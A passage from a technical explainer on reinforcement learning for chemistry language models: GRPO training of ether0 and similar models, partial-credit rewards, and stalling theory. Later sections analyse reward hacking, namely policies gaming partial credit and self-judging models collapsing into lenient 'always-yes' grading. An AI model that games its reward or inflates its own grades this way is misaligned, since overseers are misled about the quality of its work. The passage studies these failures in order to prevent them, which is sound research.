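In *MiST*, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in reaction naming rose from 12.1 to 30.1 per cent before GRPO and to 63.9 per cent after it. The abstract reports a larger gain, from 10.9 to 63.9 per cent, but 10.9 is the smaller model's starting score.

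Reaction prediction gives the clearest support for latent solvability. When Bran and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, it ended at 0.0 per cent. This is unsurprising, because at a success rate of 0.2 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups of eight contain a right answer. At the 25.2 per cent reached after SFT, about 90 per cent of groups would contain both right and wrong answers if all questions were equally hard. The smaller base model also stalled. Its reward distinguished valid SMILES from invalid strings, so it learned to write valid molecules, but almost never the right ones.

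The evidence that the continued pre-training helps is weaker. In reaction prediction, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a higher reward with it than with SFT alone. But in balancing chemical equations, SFT without it reached 45 per cent, close to the 47 per cent reached by the full sequence with GRPO. Reaction naming has ten options, so even a base model that guesses will produce many mixed groups, and it is less clear that this task needs much preparation.

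Bran and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning can unlock reasoning only if a model's symbolic competence score is above 1.5. The score before GRPO correlated with accuracy afterwards at 0.64 for reaction prediction and 0.60 for translating names. A high score is not sufficient, since continued pre-training alone raised the larger model's score to 1.67, yet the model still predicted fewer than 1 per cent of reactions. It is hard to tell from two sizes of one model family whether a high score is necessary. Bran and colleagues concede that the score works less well for crystals, whose notation is harder to corrupt in a meaningful way.

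Readiness also depends on the subject. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an earlier project, OctoThinker, applied the same GRPO recipe for general reasoning to Qwen and Llama models and obtained large gains on Qwen and none on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's earlier training on reasoning-heavy text, which had already taught it habits such as checking its own work. Yet a Qwen model scored zero on reaction prediction. Those habits don't help much if the model can't correctly write the molecule its reasoning arrives at.

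### Choosing where to stop supervised training

An SFT model's accuracy can overstate or understate how good a starting point it is for reinforcement learning. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 3,650 worked reaction mechanisms and found that it matched complete mechanisms less often than the base model did. The chemistry was mostly sound, with 59 per cent accuracy at checkpoints along the way, but the model wrote too many intermediate steps, probably because the training examples were wordy.

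A model can also have the opposite problem, scoring well after SFT but then learning little from reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models from stronger SFT checkpoints can end up significantly worse than models from weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the SFT examples, which come from another source, and the answers the policy later samples. It proposes weighting each part of the SFT loss to correct for the mismatch. The benchmark it highlights is a mathematics competition, so the size of the effect in science remains unclear.

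Two models with the same accuracy can differ as starting points. If one model always solves 30 per cent of the questions and always fails the rest, every group of its answers has zero advantage. If a second model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each question on each attempt, 94 per cent of its groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers. GRPO requires this variation within groups, which long SFT tends to remove.

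Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Solvent*, took this into account when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan multistep syntheses. The model works backwards from a target molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. It proposes a route, receives a report on which ingredients are in stock, and can revise the route in up to five turns. The verifier accepts a complete route only if every ingredient is available and every reaction fits a known pattern and accounts for the product's atoms.

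Wang and colleagues alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. SFT on explained routes and on another model's attempts raised the average success rate over four benchmarks from 0.2 to 6.3 per cent. A first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 22.8 per cent, mainly by stabilising the model's behaviour, since many earlier responses had been cut off or contained malformed stock queries. They then sampled routes from the resulting model, kept the best successful attempt for each target, and used these attempts to fine-tune an earlier version of the model.

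During this second SFT they tracked success and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They stopped after one pass through the data because further training reduced the entropy sharply. The model then succeeded on 29.2 per cent of targets, and the final round of reinforcement learning raised this to 61.9 per cent. That round also used harder targets and a reward that put more weight on solving the task, so the gain was not due to the choice of checkpoint alone.

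### Ether0's first examples

Narayanan and colleagues started ether0 from Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion parameters, and did no extra pre-training on chemistry. Bran and colleagues later measured Mistral-Small's symbolic competence at 2.32, the highest of the six larger general models they tested. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 1.09. This fits their theory, though it is one case examined in hindsight.

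For the initial SFT, Narayanan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to answer a subset of the training questions. They kept a response if it had the required format, ended in valid notation and a language model judged its reasoning complete and relevant. They didn't require the answer to be right. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on many tasks, so requiring right answers would have meant sampling over a hundred responses for each example, and would have filled the set with the easiest questions. The SFT was meant to get the policy used to producing reasoning and SMILES answers, and earlier work suggested that even inaccurate reasoning could do this.

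One drawback is that the model also imitates false chemistry. GRPO can correct some of it later, because answers that a mistake has made wrong will score below the right ones in their groups. But a mistake that doesn't affect the answer may well survive.

Long reasoning also made training inefficient in early experiments, because sampling took up most of the time and the extra text didn't improve accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues therefore had Mistral-Small shorten each response while preserving its order of ideas, its equations, and steps such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. The resulting dataset had 14,021 examples across all the task categories.

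Ether0 could sometimes learn without any SFT examples. In an early retrosynthesis experiment with no SFT, accuracy rose from zero during training. *ether0*, an announcement by Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FutureHouse, also mentions a task with no SFT examples that stayed at 0 per cent for about 100 steps, until the policy happened to get some answers right and began to improve. Several ether0 runs used 96 questions per step and four answers per question, which would produce 38,400 answers in 100 steps. A success rate far too low to show up in an ordinary test can therefore be enough to start learning, but this takes a lot of compute, and the SFT examples mainly saved time.

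### Training the specialists

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so Narayanan and colleagues next trained separate specialist models with GRPO. One specialist handled molecular formulas, functional groups and structure elucidation, another handled all the multiple-choice questions, and each remaining task had its own specialist. They count seven specialists, although their table of settings lists eight runs. They found separate training more robust than scheduling the tasks within one run, because they could tune each specialist independently. Training took 167 steps for the solubility specialist and 6,417 for the multiple-choice specialist.

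The reward was

r = format × accuracy

where both factors are 0 or 1 (one specialist could also receive an accuracy score of 0.5). Because the reward is a product, a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. If the two factors were added instead, a policy could collect half the maximum reward for format alone. Multiplying does make the start harder, since the policy must get the format and the chemistry right in the same response before it earns anything, and this is another reason to teach the format first by SFT.

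| Setting | Specialist runs | Final run on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 167 to 6,417 | 434 |
| Answers per question | 4 or 6 | 4 |
| Questions per step | 96 to 384 | 768 |
| Maximum response length | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Drift penalty β | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| New reference model | Only on restarting from a checkpoint | Every 256 steps |
| Share of questions from the buffer | 25 or 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
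| Share of questions reworded | None, or all in one run | 75 per cent |

For a fixed number of answers per step, groups of four or six leave room for more questions than larger groups do, though they look small for questions this hard. Suppose a step has 384 answers and each is right with probability 0.1. About 33 of 96 groups of four will be mixed, containing both right and wrong answers, compared with about 20 of 24 groups of sixteen. Small groups therefore let the policy learn from more questions, but a larger share of the answers is wasted and each advantage estimate is noisier. When the success rate falls to 1 per cent, both arrangements produce about four mixed groups.

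The drift penalty was weak. If the policy makes a token ten times as probable as the reference model does, the drift estimate D is 1.40, and multiplying it by the β of 0.005 gives a penalty of 0.007, while advantages are usually around 1. With the β of 0.04 that Bran and colleagues used, the penalty would be 0.056, which is still small.

Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty further, because D returns to zero and the policy can move away again from its new position. Narayanan and colleagues did this in three specialist runs, restarting from a checkpoint to push the model further. *Empowering Lightweight MLLMs with Reasoning via Long CoT SFT* (2025) dropped the penalty altogether for models that reason about images. A strong penalty is counterproductive if a developer expects the policy to learn behaviour that its starting model lacked. However, a weaker penalty does less to restrain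 changes that the reward doesn't measure.

Two other choices kept each update close to the policy that had generated the answers. The algorithm made only one update per batch, and the sampling program drew from the full distribution of tokens. Restricting sampling to the 50 most probable tokens made learning unstable, perhaps because the answers then no longer followed the probabilities used in the update.

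### A buffer of useful questions

When nine-tenths of a batch had zero advantage, as could happen with ether0, discarding those groups and resampling would have required generating about ten times as many groups. Narayanan and colleagues used a buffer instead. The program adds a question to the buffer when its group has mixed rewards, and removes it when a later group's rewards are all equal. Later batches take some questions from the buffer and the rest from the full dataset. This requires no extra sampling and favours questions of medium difficulty without manual labelling. A question that the policy solves half the time yields a mixed group of four in 87.5 per cent of attempts, so it stays in the buffer for eight draws on average, compared with about one and a half for a question solved 10 per cent of the time.

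The buffer can run dry. Let ε be the share of each batch drawn from it, f_D the zero-advantage share among questions from the dataset, and f_B the same share among buffered questions. For each question in the batch, the dataset adds (1 − ε)(1 − f_D) questions to the buffer on average, and ε · f_B leave it. The buffer lasts only if additions at least match removals, which gives

ε ≤ (1 − f_D) / (1 − f_D + f_B)

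If 20 per cent of dataset questions and 60 per cent of buffered ones produce mixed groups, then f_D is 0.8, f_B is 0.4, and at most a third of the batch can come from the buffer. To draw a larger share of the batch from the buffer in several specialist runs, Narayanan and colleagues first filled it with questions that had produced mixed groups in earlier experiments.

To test the method, they trained the reaction-prediction specialist with and without the buffer. In both runs, about 30 per cent of groups were useful at first. The buffer quickly raised this to 50 to 60 per cent. As the policy learned to solve more of the questions, the useful share fell to nearly 20 per cent without the buffer but stayed above 40 per cent with it. Accuracy on held-out questions also rose faster with the buffer. The comparison covers only the first few passes through the data for one specialist, so it demonstrates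 faster learning, not a better final model.

*ChemVLR* (2026), a project on reading chemical images, deals with the same problem before training by using the SFT model to select moderately difficult questions. This is simpler, but the selection becomes outdated as the policy improves, because some of the selected questions may become trivial and some that were rejected as too hard may become useful.

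### Merging the specialists

To combine the specialists, Narayanan and colleagues collected correct answers from the specialists' entire training runs rather than sampling new ones at the end. They filtered out poor reasoning and some undesirable molecules, then kept at most the two latest remaining answers to each question. This left 186,010 responses, to which they added the 14,021 original examples. They fine-tuned a single model on the combined data, and one pass was enough.

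SFT suits this step because the difficult part, finding right answers, is already done, and the examples now contain reasoning that led to those answers. The examples also come from models with the same origin as the new one, so they should be easier for the new model to imitate than examples from DeepSeek-R1.

The merged model then went through the four-day GRPO run on all the tasks together. The run had 434 steps with 3,072 answers each, or about 1.3 million answers in total. It no longer gave partial credit, so every accuracy score was 0 or 1. A language model had reworded three-quarters of the questions, and half of those rewrites included irrelevant details, such as a story about colleagues mixing chemicals in a laboratory. Narayanan and colleagues wanted the model being trained to cope with questions that didn't look like their templates.

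### Strange reasoning and lost abilities

The specialists' reasoning became stranger as training went on, even as their accuracy improved. After the initial SFT, a language model used to grade reasoning quality gave nearly all of their reasoning the top rating. During GRPO, responses began to include invented chemicals, words in Arabic or Cyrillic script, broken formatting and off-topic passages. Reasoning quality declined most in name translation, solubility editing and retrosynthesis. FutureHouse's announcement describes one invented word, "reductamol", which appeared around step 50 and recurred through the rest of the run.

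GRPO does nothing to prevent this, because it reinforces every token of a successful response equally. An Arabic word that appears in a correct response becomes more probable and then appears in more correct responses. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that reasoning decays most in the tasks that benefit from it least. Solubility editing fits this idea, since a version of the model trained without reasoning did about as well on it. On most tasks, however, the version that reasoned was more accurate, so the reasoning text still helps despite its oddities.

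They addressed the problem when merging the specialists. GPT-4.1 rated each response as great, alright or bad, and they removed the bad ones. To test the filter, they ran the merging and final training once with it and once without. The model trained with the filter reasoned slightly better and scored a few percentage points higher on the test questions, and people who compared the two models preferred its reasoning. They lost almost no data by filtering, because the specialists had usually answered each question several times.

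But after the filter removed Arabic characters, the model began to use Cyrillic ones during the final GRPO phase. Narayanan and colleagues then added a fixed rule that rejected any response containing characters from a long list of scripts. Both filters clean the examples that the final phase starts from, but neither changes the reward during that phase. They make strange reasoning less likely at the start, and so less likely to be reinforced by accident, but new quirks can still develop.

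Chemistry experts who rated samples of the finished model's reasoning found it generally coherent, but the announcement says that some chemists consider it too alien to be useful. The disagreement matters most to chemists who want to know why the model proposed a molecule, since those who only want candidates to test can ignore the reasoning and check the molecule.

Ether0 also lost some of its base model's abilities. It can no longer hold a conversation or follow general instructions well, and it does poorly on standardised chemistry tests such as ChemBench. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the loss of conversational ability to the intensive reinforcement learning. The later training sets contained only chemistry questions with a molecule or a reaction as the answer, so nothing in them rewarded other skills.

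Similar losses can occur between chemistry tasks. When Bran and colleagues used GRPO to train their 7-billion-parameter model to name reactions, its accuracy at predicting reactions fell from 25.2 to 12.6 per cent. Training on all the tasks together, as in ether0's final phase, protects only those tasks. FutureHouse made ether0 available as a tool for its chemistry agent, so another model can handle the conversation and call ether0 when the task requires a molecule.

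## Deciding whether partly right answers earn reward

Suppose the task is to give an ester with the formula C₄H₈O₂, and the policy samples eight answers. Three have the right formula but aren't esters, such as butanoic acid, and the other five have the wrong formula. A binary reward gives all eight answers 0, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Awarding half a point for the right formula would produce a learning signal, but it would reinforce three wrong answers.

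The choice matters most on hard questions, where many groups contain no right answer. A developer who gives partial credit hopes that a policy that has learned to count atoms will find the ester sooner. This can work, but the policy may also stall, collecting the half-point repeatedly without getting any further.

### Forms of partial credit

Verifiers compute partial credit differently for different kinds of answers. In the table, a is the number of items in the answer, b is the number in the reference, and c is the number in both.

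| Form | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Points per constraint | m/K, if the answer meets m of K requirements | Right formula but no ester: 0.5 |
| Rubric points | Points earned divided by points available | An explanation earns 4 of 6 points: 0.67 |
| Similarity to the reference | c/(a + b − c), the Tanimoto similarity | Molecules with 40 and 44 substructures share 30: 0.56 |
| Error scale for a number | 1 − d/s, or 0 if the error d exceeds the scale s | A boiling point is 5 °C out on a scale of 20 °C: 0.75 |
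| Overlap for a set | 2c/(a + b) | The answer lists 8 binding sites, and 6 are among the protein's 10: 0.67 |
| Credit for steps | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, over T steps | Three of four steps are valid and earn 0.25 each: 0.75 |

Rubric points differ from points per constraint only in that some criteria can count for more than others.

Recent scientific models combine several of these forms. Sage S2.1 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, can read molecular graphs, biological sequences and spectra as well as text. According to the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), its verifiers score predicted sites and sets by overlap, and numbers by a fixed error scale or tolerance. They score molecules by chemical equivalence, structural similarity and task constraints, and give partial credit on some tasks. The language model stays frozen during GRPO training,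 which adjusts only the components that translate scientific data into its input. The model's 33 main benchmarks cover skills such as coding, search and computer use, so they don't measure how much the partial credit helped.

*Logos*, which designs molecules from written descriptions, sums many rewards. An exact match with the reference molecule has a weight of 0.2. So does a "smooth" match, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one molecule's InChI string (a text notation for molecules) into the other's. Every other term, including Tanimoto similarity, correct formatting and a chain of reasoning above a minimum length, has a weight of 0.1. A valid molecule close to the reference therefore loses the 0.2 for an exact match but keeps most of the remaining reward.

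Molecules with similar strings can have very different properties. The InChI strings of ethanol and dimethyl ether have 33 and 28 characters, and nine edits turn one into the other. If the score is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the longer length, the two molecules are 73 per cent similar, although ethanol is a drinkable liquid and dimethyl ether is a flammable gas.

On the ChEBI-20 benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter Logos model's outputs had an average similarity of 0.86 to the reference molecules, measured by comparing the surroundings of each atom, and matched them exactly 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 scored 0.59 and 25 per cent, so training with these rewards produced a capable model. The gap between similarity and exact matches could come from a policy that learned to produce near misses or from a good model that sometimes makes small mistakes.

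Narayanan and colleagues used partial credit more sparingly, giving it only to the ether0 specialist for molecular formulas, functional groups and structure elucidation. An answer with the right formula that failed another requirement earned 0.5. Structure elucidation questions include the formula, so a policy could earn the 0.5 with any arrangement of the right atoms. They don't report that the policy gamed this credit.

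### What GRPO does with fractional rewards

Three of the eight answers to the ester question are half right and earn a reward of 0.5, and the other five earn 0. The mean is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so each half-right answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward, so the advantages would be the same if the three answers were fully right and earned 1 each, or if the partial credit were only 0.1.

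The amount of credit matters once the group also contains a fully right answer. The table shows the advantages for several groups of eight answers.

| Rewards in the group | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.5, five at 0 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One at 1, five at 0.5, two at 0 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| One at 1, five at 0.2, two at 0 | +2.54 | −0.17 | −0.85 |
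| One at 1, seven at 0 (binary) | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Eight at 0.5 | none | 0 | none |

The middle three rows show the same eight answers under different rewards. When partly right answers earn half a point, the five partly right answers have a combined advantage of +1.04, more than half that of the single right answer. The update therefore makes them more likely, even though the policy has just produced a right answer. With a credit of 0.2 or a binary reward, the update makes them less likely.

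At a credit of 0.5, partly right answers score above the group's mean whenever the group contains more wrong answers than fully right ones. At a credit of 0.2, they do so only when there are more than four wrong answers for every fully right one. As the policy improves, partly right answers therefore stop scoring above the mean sooner with a low credit, which still provides just as strong a signal in groups with no fully right answer.

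Similarity scores also rarely tie, so GRPO can give a large advantage to a molecule that scores only slightly higher than the others. Suppose seven molecules have a similarity of 0.60 to the reference and one has 0.62. The last one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer in the group, although the difference may be chemically meaningless. A developer can reduce this effect by rounding the scores or rewarding only similarities above a threshold.

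Partial credit can lead to the situation in the last row of the table, where the policy always gets the formula right but never produces an ester. Every answer then earns 0.5, and the group has zero advantage again. If the policy then samples one ester alongside seven half-right answers, the ester gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as under a binary reward. The policy can therefore still learn from a right answer when it samples one, but earlier training may have made right answers so improbable that it hardly ever does.

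### Why probable, mediocre answers attract the policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how this happens. Their theory concerns a simplified policy with a single prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has a score, and the policy converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes an output's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training changes the scores in tiny steps to raise the average reward. If the outputs have nothing in common, the score of output y changes at the rate

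π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's current average reward. An output's score rises if its reward is above average. But the rise is also proportional to the output's probability, so a likely output with a fairly good reward can gain on an unlikely one with the best reward.

One of their simulations has five outputs. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5. The other three have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 0.45. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so the best output's score initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the mediocre output's much larger gain initially lowers the best output's probability.

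As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the average reward approaches 0.8. The mediocre output then has almost no advantage, and little pulls the policy away from it. If the probability of the best output has fallen to 0.001, its score rises at a rate of only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, so the policy can eventually escape but takes a long time to do so.

Shang and colleagues then repeated the simulation with the mediocre output's reward cut to −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, and the best output's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while the others fall, so the policy moves straight to the best output. The difference in training time between the two cases grew as they lowered the best output's starting probability from 0.15 to 0.05. They found similar trends when they estimated the updates from sampled outputs, as real training does.

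Their main theorem bounds the delay in terms of p, the starting probability of the best output. If the mediocre output keeps its reward, the time to reach a nearly optimal average reward is at least a constant times p^(−14/13). If the mediocre output gets the lowest reward, the time is at most another constant times 1/p. As p approaches 0, the gap between the two times grows without limit.

The theorem proves that stalling can happen but is less informative about how severe it will be in practice. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as p^(−1/13). If p falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the ratio roughly doubles, while 1/p grows ten thousandfold. The true delay could be much longer than the bound. The conditions of the detailed version also imply that the policy initially gives the mediocre output at least 88 per cent of the time, but the simulation suggests that stalling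 can occur well outside those conditions.

A policy may stall even when the verifier awards every half-point correctly, to an answer that meets half the requirements. Stalling therefore differs from gaming, in which a policy exploits the way a verifier computes partial credit.

The theory also predicts that partial credit does little harm in two situations. If the credit is below the policy's current average reward, training generally doesn't make partly right answers more likely. And if partly right answers are very unlikely at the start, rewarding them hardly affects training.

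#### When near misses lead to the right answer

Real answers share words, symbols and lines of reasoning, unlike the outputs considered so far. Shang and colleagues represent this overlap by giving each output a vector of features, so that changing one output's score also affects the scores of others. If the features of the best and the mediocre output point in opposing directions, training toward the mediocre output lowers the best one's score. The stall then lasts longer, and for some starting policies it never ends.

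If the mediocre output and the best output have similar features, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. Under certain conditions on the feature vectors, the mediocre output no longer causes a stall. When the two are extremely similar, denying credit to the mediocre output can even prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one, because each penalty for the mediocre output also lowers the best one's score.

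This probably matters a lot in chemistry. A molecule with one methyl group on the wrong carbon shares most of its SMILES string, and presumably most of the reasoning behind it, with the right molecule, so partial credit should help move the policy toward the right answer. A peroxide with the right number of oxygen atoms has much less in common with a target that contains an ester, so credit for the formula alone seems riskier. The theory suggests this distinction, but nobody has measured these similarities in a chemical language model.

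The analysis leaves out a lot. A real policy is a neural network that learns from many prompts at once and estimates each update from a limited number of answers. The analysis also uses the difference between an output's reward and the average reward, while GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### Two constraints at half a point each

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models using tasks in which only following instructions mattered. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. One reward gave the policy 0.5 for each constraint it met, while the other gave it 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with 16 prompts per step and 96 answers per prompt.

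One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The first constraint is much easier. When each constraint earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one, but it could learn both with the binary reward.

In another pair, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers, and each word had to be on a new line. The untrained model met these two constraints about equally often, and both rewards worked well. Shang and colleagues also found this contrast between uneven and even pairs in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 1 billion.

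However, the binary reward was much less reliable than this suggests. In the main Qwen experiment, it taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether the policy sampled enough fully right answers during training, and it varied even with a fixed random seed. A developer would therefore be choosing between a policy stuck on one constraint and roughly even odds of learning both or neither. If the runs are independent, three attempts with the binary reward give about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, so it is a good option when runs are cheap.

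An uneven start doesn't always lead to stalling either. Shang and colleagues tried two more uneven pairs of constraints on the Qwen model. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required an opening verb and a count from 10 to 50 that included only multiples of 7. With partial credit, the policy quickly learned both constraints in each pair, while the binary reward worked for only one of the pairs. The starting probabilities are evidently a useful warning sign, but they don't determine whether training stalls.

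These tasks also suited a binary reward better than many scientific tasks would. Each step had 1,536 answers, all of which had to meet the same two constraints. If one answer in 10,000 is fully right, about one step in seven contains a right answer, and roughly 150 appear over 1,000 steps. What the policy learns from each can apply directly to every other prompt. Chemistry questions require different molecules, so a rare success on one may help less with the next.

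### Checklists and noisy judges

Partial credit can also help when the verifier makes many mistakes. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 turned each of about 56,000 prompts into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A second language model judged each response against the checklist, and the reward was the share of questions the judge answered "yes". Training never used exact rules for checking responses, so Dash and colleagues could use such rules to measure the result.

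Checklist rewards raised the model's score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with automatically checkable instructions, from 73.9 to 84.2 per cent with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0 per cent with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the exact rules raised it to 88.9 per cent, so checklist rewards achieved most of that gain without an exact verifier.

Giving a single verdict on the whole response led to a score of 80.8 per cent with the smaller judge, 3.4 points lower than with checklists. With the larger judge, it led to 85.6 per cent, slightly higher than with checklists. The checklists therefore seem to help mainly by compensating for a weak judge.

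The judges' error rates fit this explanation. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the smaller judge accepted only 48 per cent of fully right responses when it gave one verdict on the whole response, but it correctly marked 87 per cent of met requirements as met when it assessed them one at a time. Averaging several verdicts also cancels some random errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of an average of K verdicts is at most 1/(4K), so the maximum falls from 0.25 for a single verdict to 0.05 for five requirements.

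Against this reduction in noise, partial credit introduces a bias, because incomplete responses now earn something. Dash and colleagues derived a condition under which the checklist still gives the better update for an incomplete response:

(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1) · Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

q is the share of incomplete responses the judge rejects when it gives a single verdict on the whole response. When it judges each requirement separately, p′ is the share of met requirements it accepts and q′ is the share of missed ones it rejects. Δ is the share of requirements the response meets.

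For the smaller judge, q is 0.662, p′ is 0.873 and q′ is 0.717. If a response meets one of a checklist's three requirements, Δ is 1/3, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.34, so the checklist gives the better update. If the response meets two, the left side rises to 0.54 and the guarantee no longer holds, though the checklist might still be better because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Partial credit distorts training most on answers that are nearly right, because they receive the most undeserved credit.

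A checklist score can also fail to reflect what matters to the user. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books with their authors, a reason for each choice, a numbered list and a cheerful closing line. A response that leaves out both authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8, the same as one that leaves out only the closing line, although many users would find it much less useful.

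Poor checklists limit the gains too. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the score was 75.1 per cent when the starting model wrote the checklists, 82.4 per cent when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, and 85.9 per cent when they listed the prompts' true constraints. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists but the starting model as a fixed judge, the score didn't improve.

These results favour checklists when the judge is weak, but they don't isolate the effect of partial credit. With a checklist, the judge answers easier questions than it would for a single verdict, and incomplete answers also earn reward. Rewarding answers only when they pass every item on the same checklist would separate the two effects. In chemistry, the easier questions often help only a little, because a program like RDKit can check a formula or a functional group with almost no noise.

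#### When the model grades itself

Dash and colleagues also tried using the model under training as its own judge, which avoids running a second model. The policy could then raise its reward either by writing better responses or by answering yes more often when it graded them. Without safeguards, the judge became too lenient, a failure they call always-yes collapse. The measured reward improved while the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 steps.

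The main cause of the collapse is that the same parameters produce both the answers and the grades. A self-judge that gave a single verdict could drift in the same way. To stop the collapse, the researchers trained the model's grading on examples with known labels and on some of its own recent responses, took several votes on each requirement, and penalised yes votes on responses that had failed the checklist overall. The best run reached 77.0 per cent after 100 steps.

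They also changed the reward so that a response earned 1 for passing every item and β times its checklist score otherwise. With β at 0.5, a response that passed four items out of five would earn 0.4 instead of 0.8. This widens the gap between complete and incomplete responses, but under GRPO it has no effect in a group where every response is incomplete, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β.

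### Credit for steps

A policy can also earn credit for the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, with process rewards, which add up scores for individual steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute if a verifier exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect, and easier to game if the developer specifies them badly.

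On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters reached 63.73 per cent accuracy after GRPO with process rewards alone, compared with 53.75 per cent with outcome rewards alone. Its reasoning also contained more valid steps. When the two rewards were combined, results generally improved as the process reward was given more weight. The exception was a mixture with only a tenth of the weight on process, which did worse than outcome rewards alone, perhaps because the two signals conflicted.

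The model trained on process rewards tended to get the arithmetic right but structure its solutions inconsistently, while the one trained on outcome rewards wrote short solutions with errors in the derivation. A model that solves about half the questions usually has right and wrong answers in the same group, so process rewards probably did more than supply a signal for groups that had none. They may have taught the model to work in small, checkable steps, which a model of this size needs more than a larger one would.

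It is unclear how far this result carries over to science. The unit and equation checks in *Physics-R1* are a kind of process reward, but together with its other tests they barely raised accuracy. Most scientific reasoning also contains steps that no simple program can check, so developers have to train a model to score them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming. A check of the final answer is much harder to game if the verifier is trustworthy. A reward that only counts good steps would also give almost full credit to a wrong chemical structure that follows five plausible steps.

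### Starting with partial credit and then removing it

A developer can change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment with a policy that almost never produced a fully right answer at the start. Training it on partial rewards first and then on binary ones worked better than using binary rewards from the beginning. They suggest adapting the reward to the question and the stage of training.

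Narayanan and colleagues followed a similar order with ether0, giving half-points to one specialist but none in the final run. The half-points could help the specialist find right answers without permanently rewarding answers that got only the formula right.

Whether the first phase helps depends on how the policy learns to earn the partial credit. Suppose it gets the formula right in 5 per cent of its answers to the ester question, and a tenth of those are esters. Only 0.5 per cent of its answers are then fully right, and 4 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one. If partial credit raises the share with the right formula to 60 per cent and a tenth of those are still esters, 6 per cent of answers are fully right and 39 per cent of groups contain at least one, which is ample for training with a binary reward.

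But the policy could also get the formula right 60 per cent of the time by repeating a few familiar acids, with only one in a thousand of those molecules being an ester. Fully right answers would then make up 0.06 per cent of the total, and only one group in 200 would contain one. Switching to a binary reward then would leave the policy worse off than when it started. The average reward rises in both cases, so a developer has to track the share of fully right answers separately to know when to switch or whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

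## How models game partial credit

Suppose 20 per cent of a policy's answers to the ester question are fully right, and another 40 per cent have only the right formula and earn half a point each. The average reward is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. After more training, 5 per cent of the answers are fully right and 90 per cent have only the right formula. The average reward has risen to 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, but the policy now produces an ester only a quarter as often.

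A policy is gaming partial credit when its reward rises or holds steady while correctness falls. Gaming can leave the model worse than it was before training, while a stalled policy wastes the training run but keeps the right answers it already had. Real cases often fall in between, with reward rising a lot and correctness changing little.

In this case, the policy gamed the reward even though the verifier awarded every half-point correctly, so accurate checking alone does not prevent gaming. Verifier errors do, however, give the policy more to exploit.

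### When a shortcut pays

A simple calculation shows when gaming is worthwhile. It is an illustration, not a model of any particular training run. Suppose the policy can respond to a question in two ways. A shortcut earns the partial credit c with probability q and is never fully right. An honest attempt is fully right with probability p, which earns 1, and partly right with probability s, which earns c. The average rewards are qc for the shortcut and p + sc for the honest attempt, so the shortcut wins when

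c > p / (q − s)

provided that q is greater than s. For the ester question, the shortcut might be to name a familiar acid with the right formula, which works 95 per cent of the time. Suppose 40 per cent of honest attempts are partly right.

| Honest attempts fully right (p) | Credit above which the shortcut wins | Shortcut's average reward if c = 0.5 | Honest attempt's average reward if c = 0.5 |
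|---|---|---|---|
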